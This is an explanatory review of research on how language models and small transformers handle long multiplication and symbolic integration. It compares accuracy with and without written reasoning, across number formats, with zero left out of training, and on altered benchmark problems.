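Models from 2025 and 2026 still do poorly on long products when they must answer immediately. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without written reasoning, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit products. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that zeros matter as well as length, with accuracy depending strongly on the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16 and 4,321 × 3,456 scores 64.

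Results on arithmetic change when models write out their reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models of that year on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. Each task had 500 problems, and an answer had to match the correct one on the first 15 significant digits. The table covers the five models they ran both with long reasoning and with little or none.

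| Model | Products right, little or no reasoning | Products right, long reasoning | Tokens per product, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The prompt forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check what the commercial models did internally, so they treat these models' scores as upper bounds on performance without tools. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so its newer models can probably do at least as well.

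With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's answers were usually wrong but not random. Kreitner and colleagues also scored each answer by the fraction of its 15 digits that came before the first error, and GPT-5 averaged 30.9%. The wrong answers alone had about three correct leading digits on average, so the model could estimate a product with little reasoning, though it needed thousands of tokens to calculate one exactly.

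### How the numbers are written

Part of the difficulty comes from how models read and write numbers. Most models split a long number into chunks of up to three digits, and they write an answer from left to right although carries move from right to left. To address this, Lee and colleagues changed the order or format of the digits, and McLeish and colleagues changed the signals that mark each digit's position. Kreitner and colleagues, who review several such attempts, say that these changes improve on the standard formats but do not make arithmetic perfect.

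Their own method turns each number into a single token containing the binary code computers use to store it, with separate parts for the sign, size and digits. With this format, networks of about 117 million parameters learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly after training on millions of examples of each task. Small transformers can therefore learn to multiply precisely when numbers are in a suitable format, so the earlier failures do not show a fixed limit of the design.

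Reading digits one at a time is not enough for accurate multiplication, however. The two Gemini models were the only ones tested that read digits this way, and they scored lowest on multiplication when using long reasoning.

### Arithmetic without zero

A change in the problem can also introduce something absent from the training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 sums of two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10. The test used zero as a number, in problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. None of the networks could solve these problems, no matter how long they were trained, and two larger models with a billion parameters also failed.

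Including a few problems containing zero in the training set made a large difference. One network, first trained on English text with the arithmetic removed, scored above 60% when 64 of its 10,000 training problems contained zero, and above 90% when 1,024 did. A network without the English training needed about twice as many to reach the same scores.

Nine was also hard when the researchers left it out of training instead, but digits in the middle of the range were easier, possibly because networks can place an unfamiliar digit between its neighbours better than beyond the end of the range. The failure on zero is not very surprising, because the training problems gave the network almost no information about what the symbol meant by itself. The 2019 integration network had a similar gap with integrals that need special functions.

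### The same changes in calculus

Larger whole numbers usually have more digits, so arithmetic tests tend to change size and length together. Calculus tests can change the size of the coefficients and the length of the expression separately. The 2019 integration network became less accurate when coefficients rose well above 100, and also when expressions had more than 15 operators. Its accuracy fell gradually with extra operators, whereas T5's accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0% with one extra digit. This difference may come from the training rather than the subject, because the integration network trained on tens of millions of varied problems and T5 on about a thousand short sums.

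**Composition.** In both subjects, a model can solve the parts and fail on the whole. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models separately on two skills, calculating a value, as in A = 1 + 2, and picking out one value from a list. The models learned both almost perfectly. When the test combined the skills by asking for C, given A = 1 + 2, B = 2 + 3 and C = 4 + 5, the three sizes of model scored between 32% and 36%.

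Kudo and colleagues then replaced the arithmetic with operations on strings, so that 12 + 34 became 1234 and the model only had to copy. The largest model's score rose from 35.9% to 86.9%. The 2019 integration network also did much better when it only had to copy coefficients than when it had to divide them.

That difference does not explain why the network failed on sums of integrals it could solve individually, since the sums required no further calculation. Adding another integral seems to have disrupted its recognition of those it could already solve.

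Writing a problem in an unfamiliar form can lower accuracy in arithmetic as well as calculus, but the effect depends on what a model trained on. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to pass sums to a calculator. After training on digits, it correctly handled only 15.6% of questions with number words, such as "twenty seven". After training on words, it correctly handled 98.7% of questions with digits. Replacing variable names with unfamiliar letters did not harm the performance of Kudo and colleagues' models in arithmetic, but it did harm that of small networks in tests of calculus.

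*GSM-Symbolic*, a study of altered school word problems, found a similar effect. According to Shalyt and colleagues, trivial complications could lower success rates by up to 65%. The largest drop in ASyMOB, their own test of algebra and calculus, was 60.9%. *GSM-Symbolic* mainly altered the wording, so it tested reading as well as mathematics. ASyMOB altered only the symbols, so a drop there is a clearer sign of a weakness in mathematics.

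Early and later studies differ on whether writing out steps helps. It did not help GPT-3 with larger products in Dziri and colleagues' study, and the largest of Kudo and colleagues' models still scored only 33.7% with it. It also did not help small networks simplify polynomials. In later studies, long reasoning raised GPT-5's score on products from 14.2% to 97.8%, and the three models in ASyMOB that kept most of their accuracy when the problems were changed all reason at length.

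The difference probably comes from how the models write out their working. The early networks learned to fill in a fixed layout, and a mistake early in the layout spoiled the rest. Newer models choose their own steps and can check or redo a calculation. But if one exact product takes thousands of tokens, a derivation with several products may exceed the token limit, or the model may cut its working short. Kreitner and colleagues give this as a reason to reduce the number of tokens that arithmetic takes.

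### Why small networks integrated well and multiplied badly

In 2019, small transformers appeared to learn mathematics in the opposite order from people, who learn to multiply years before they learn to integrate. One transformer solved more than 90% of new integrals of the kinds it had trained on, while another scored only about 50% on arithmetic problems that mixed all four operations with brackets. In 2021, transformers trained on two million long multiplications still got at most 1% right.

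Integration and arithmetic require different things of a network. The integral of 2x·cos(x²) is sin(x²). The x² in the answer is already in the problem, and the factor 2x is a sign that the expression came from differentiating a function of x². Similarly, the integral of (3x² + 1)·cos(x³ + x) is sin(x³ + x). A network can learn to recognise this form and copy the expression inside the cosine into the answer.

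In long multiplication, the form of the problem is little help in finding the answer. Changing one digit of the problem can change every digit of the answer, as in 3,333 × 3 = 9,999 and 3,334 × 3 = 10,002. Form can help a little with the digits at the two ends of a product, which are the digits that Deng and colleagues' models learned.

The integration test also suited the network in other ways. Its problems seldom needed difficult arithmetic, and those made by differentiating a known answer kept traces of that answer. The training sets were far larger.

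Exact marking, which requires every digit to be correct, widened the gap between these results and those on arithmetic. The small transformers that multiplied 5 × 5 matrices almost perfectly did a lot of arithmetic, but their answers were accurate only to about three significant digits. They would have scored close to zero on a test that required every digit of a long product.

### The arithmetic inside calculus

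Since calculus problems contain numbers, a wrong answer may come from the calculus or from the arithmetic. To integrate 17cos(83x), a model needs calculus to know that the answer contains a sine, and arithmetic to form the coefficient 17/83. Copying coefficients into place needs no arithmetic.

Some of the errors that Welleck and colleagues print for the 2019 integration network have the right form but the wrong number. The network integrated the constant −241 as −239x − 14400, and 34cos(77x) as sin(77x). Other errors cannot be explained by a slip in arithmetic. For 123ˣ, the network gave 123ˣ/(1 + log(123)) instead of 123ˣ/log(123). For 4ˣ + x⁴⁶⁵ + 1, it integrated the last two terms correctly but wrote eˣ instead of 4ˣ/log(4) for the first. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how common each kind of error is.

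A better estimate comes from tests in which a program took over the calculation. The table combines results from earlier sections on the polynomial networks of Agarwal and colleagues and the integration system of Ünsal and colleagues. The last column shows the share of failures that disappeared.

| Problems | Failures when the network calculates | Failures when a program calculates | Share removed |
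|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with larger coefficients | 15.4% | 4.3% | 72% |
| Polynomials with more terms | 20.5% | 10.5% | 49% |
| Polynomials of higher degree | about 10% | about 10% | about none |
| Integrals of k·cos(mx) | 20.7% | 0.0% | all |
| Integrals of k·tan(mx) | 17.4% | 14.1% | 19% |

The polynomial rows are more reliable because the same kind of network did the algebra in both cases. In the integration rows, the program applied the rules as well as calculating, so it would also have removed some errors in calculus. Those rows also compare two different networks. Arithmetic clearly explains most failures where the difficulty is in the coefficients, but much less where the expression itself is longer or more complicated.

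ASyMOB allows a rough estimate of how arithmetic affects the scores of general language models, because the random numbers it adds to problems require more arithmetic, while the letters and identities it adds require almost none. The table shows the average scores without code for the three models that held up best (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) and, separately, for the other ten.

| Models | Original problems | Added letters | Two- or three-digit numbers | Inserted identities |
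|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 94.7% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 81.3% |
| Other ten | 62.9% | 48.9% | 35.2% | 25.9% |

The ten weaker models lost 14 points when letters were added to the problems and about 28 when numbers were added. Arithmetic therefore probably accounts for at most half of the drop with numbers. The share may be smaller, because the versions with numbers have one in every possible place, while many of the versions with letters have only one or two letters. The best three models did almost as well with numbers as with letters, so arithmetic with numbers of this size explains very little for them.

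The inserted identities caused the largest fall for the ten weaker models, 37 points, but involved almost no arithmetic. Those failures must come from trouble simplifying the expressions, keeping track of them or recognising the original problem inside them. Shalyt and colleagues did not sort wrong answers by cause, so it is unclear from the scores which of these was responsible. It is also unclear how much arithmetic matters for numbers of eight or ten digits, because the published averages mix long numbers with short ones.

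### Pattern matching or removable limits

The shared failures may mean that the models match patterns and have no general rule. This fits the products with correct first and last digits but wrong middle digits, the right answers that followed wrong steps, and the integrals that a network could solve separately but not as a sum. It also fits the ASyMOB problems that some models failed after researchers merely inserted a few 1s. Shalyt and colleagues take this view of language models in general, as *GSM-Symbolic* did before them. Karpas and colleagues predicted in 2022 that larger models would improve at arithmetic but never match the reliability of a 1970s pocket calculator.

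The failures may instead come from limits of training, working space and number format, which developers can reduce. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right in 2023, and by 2026 most models got more than 90% right without written reasoning. A new number format let small networks multiply almost perfectly. A few dozen examples taught a network much of what it had lacked about zero. Dziri and colleagues themselves said they could not afford to test larger training runs or the largest models, and invited others to do so.

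GPT-5's results on long products are hard to explain as stored patterns. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set could contain, so a model that gets nearly all such products right must be carrying out some general procedure. GPT-5 does this only when it writes out its working. When it answered at once, it got one product in seven right and mostly produced good estimates, as a collection of shortcuts would. The same model can therefore use a general procedure under one condition and shortcuts under another.

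A procedure does not guarantee the right answer, even with long reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens per product than GPT-5 but got fewer than half of the products right. Karpas and colleagues' prediction still holds in a narrow sense, since a pocket calculator gets every product right, up to the digits it can display, without using 8,749 tokens.

For calculus, there is less evidence that the limits are removable. Welleck and colleagues tested only the 2019 network on altered coefficients and on sums, and the models tested in ASyMOB date from 2025 or earlier. Current models have handled several integrals in one prompt, but they gave separate answers and never had to combine them. A more direct test would have a current model integrate 14cos(58x) + 46cos(84x) and many similar sums, first with no written reasoning and then with no limit on it. If the model failed only without written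 reasoning, its failures would match those in long multiplication.
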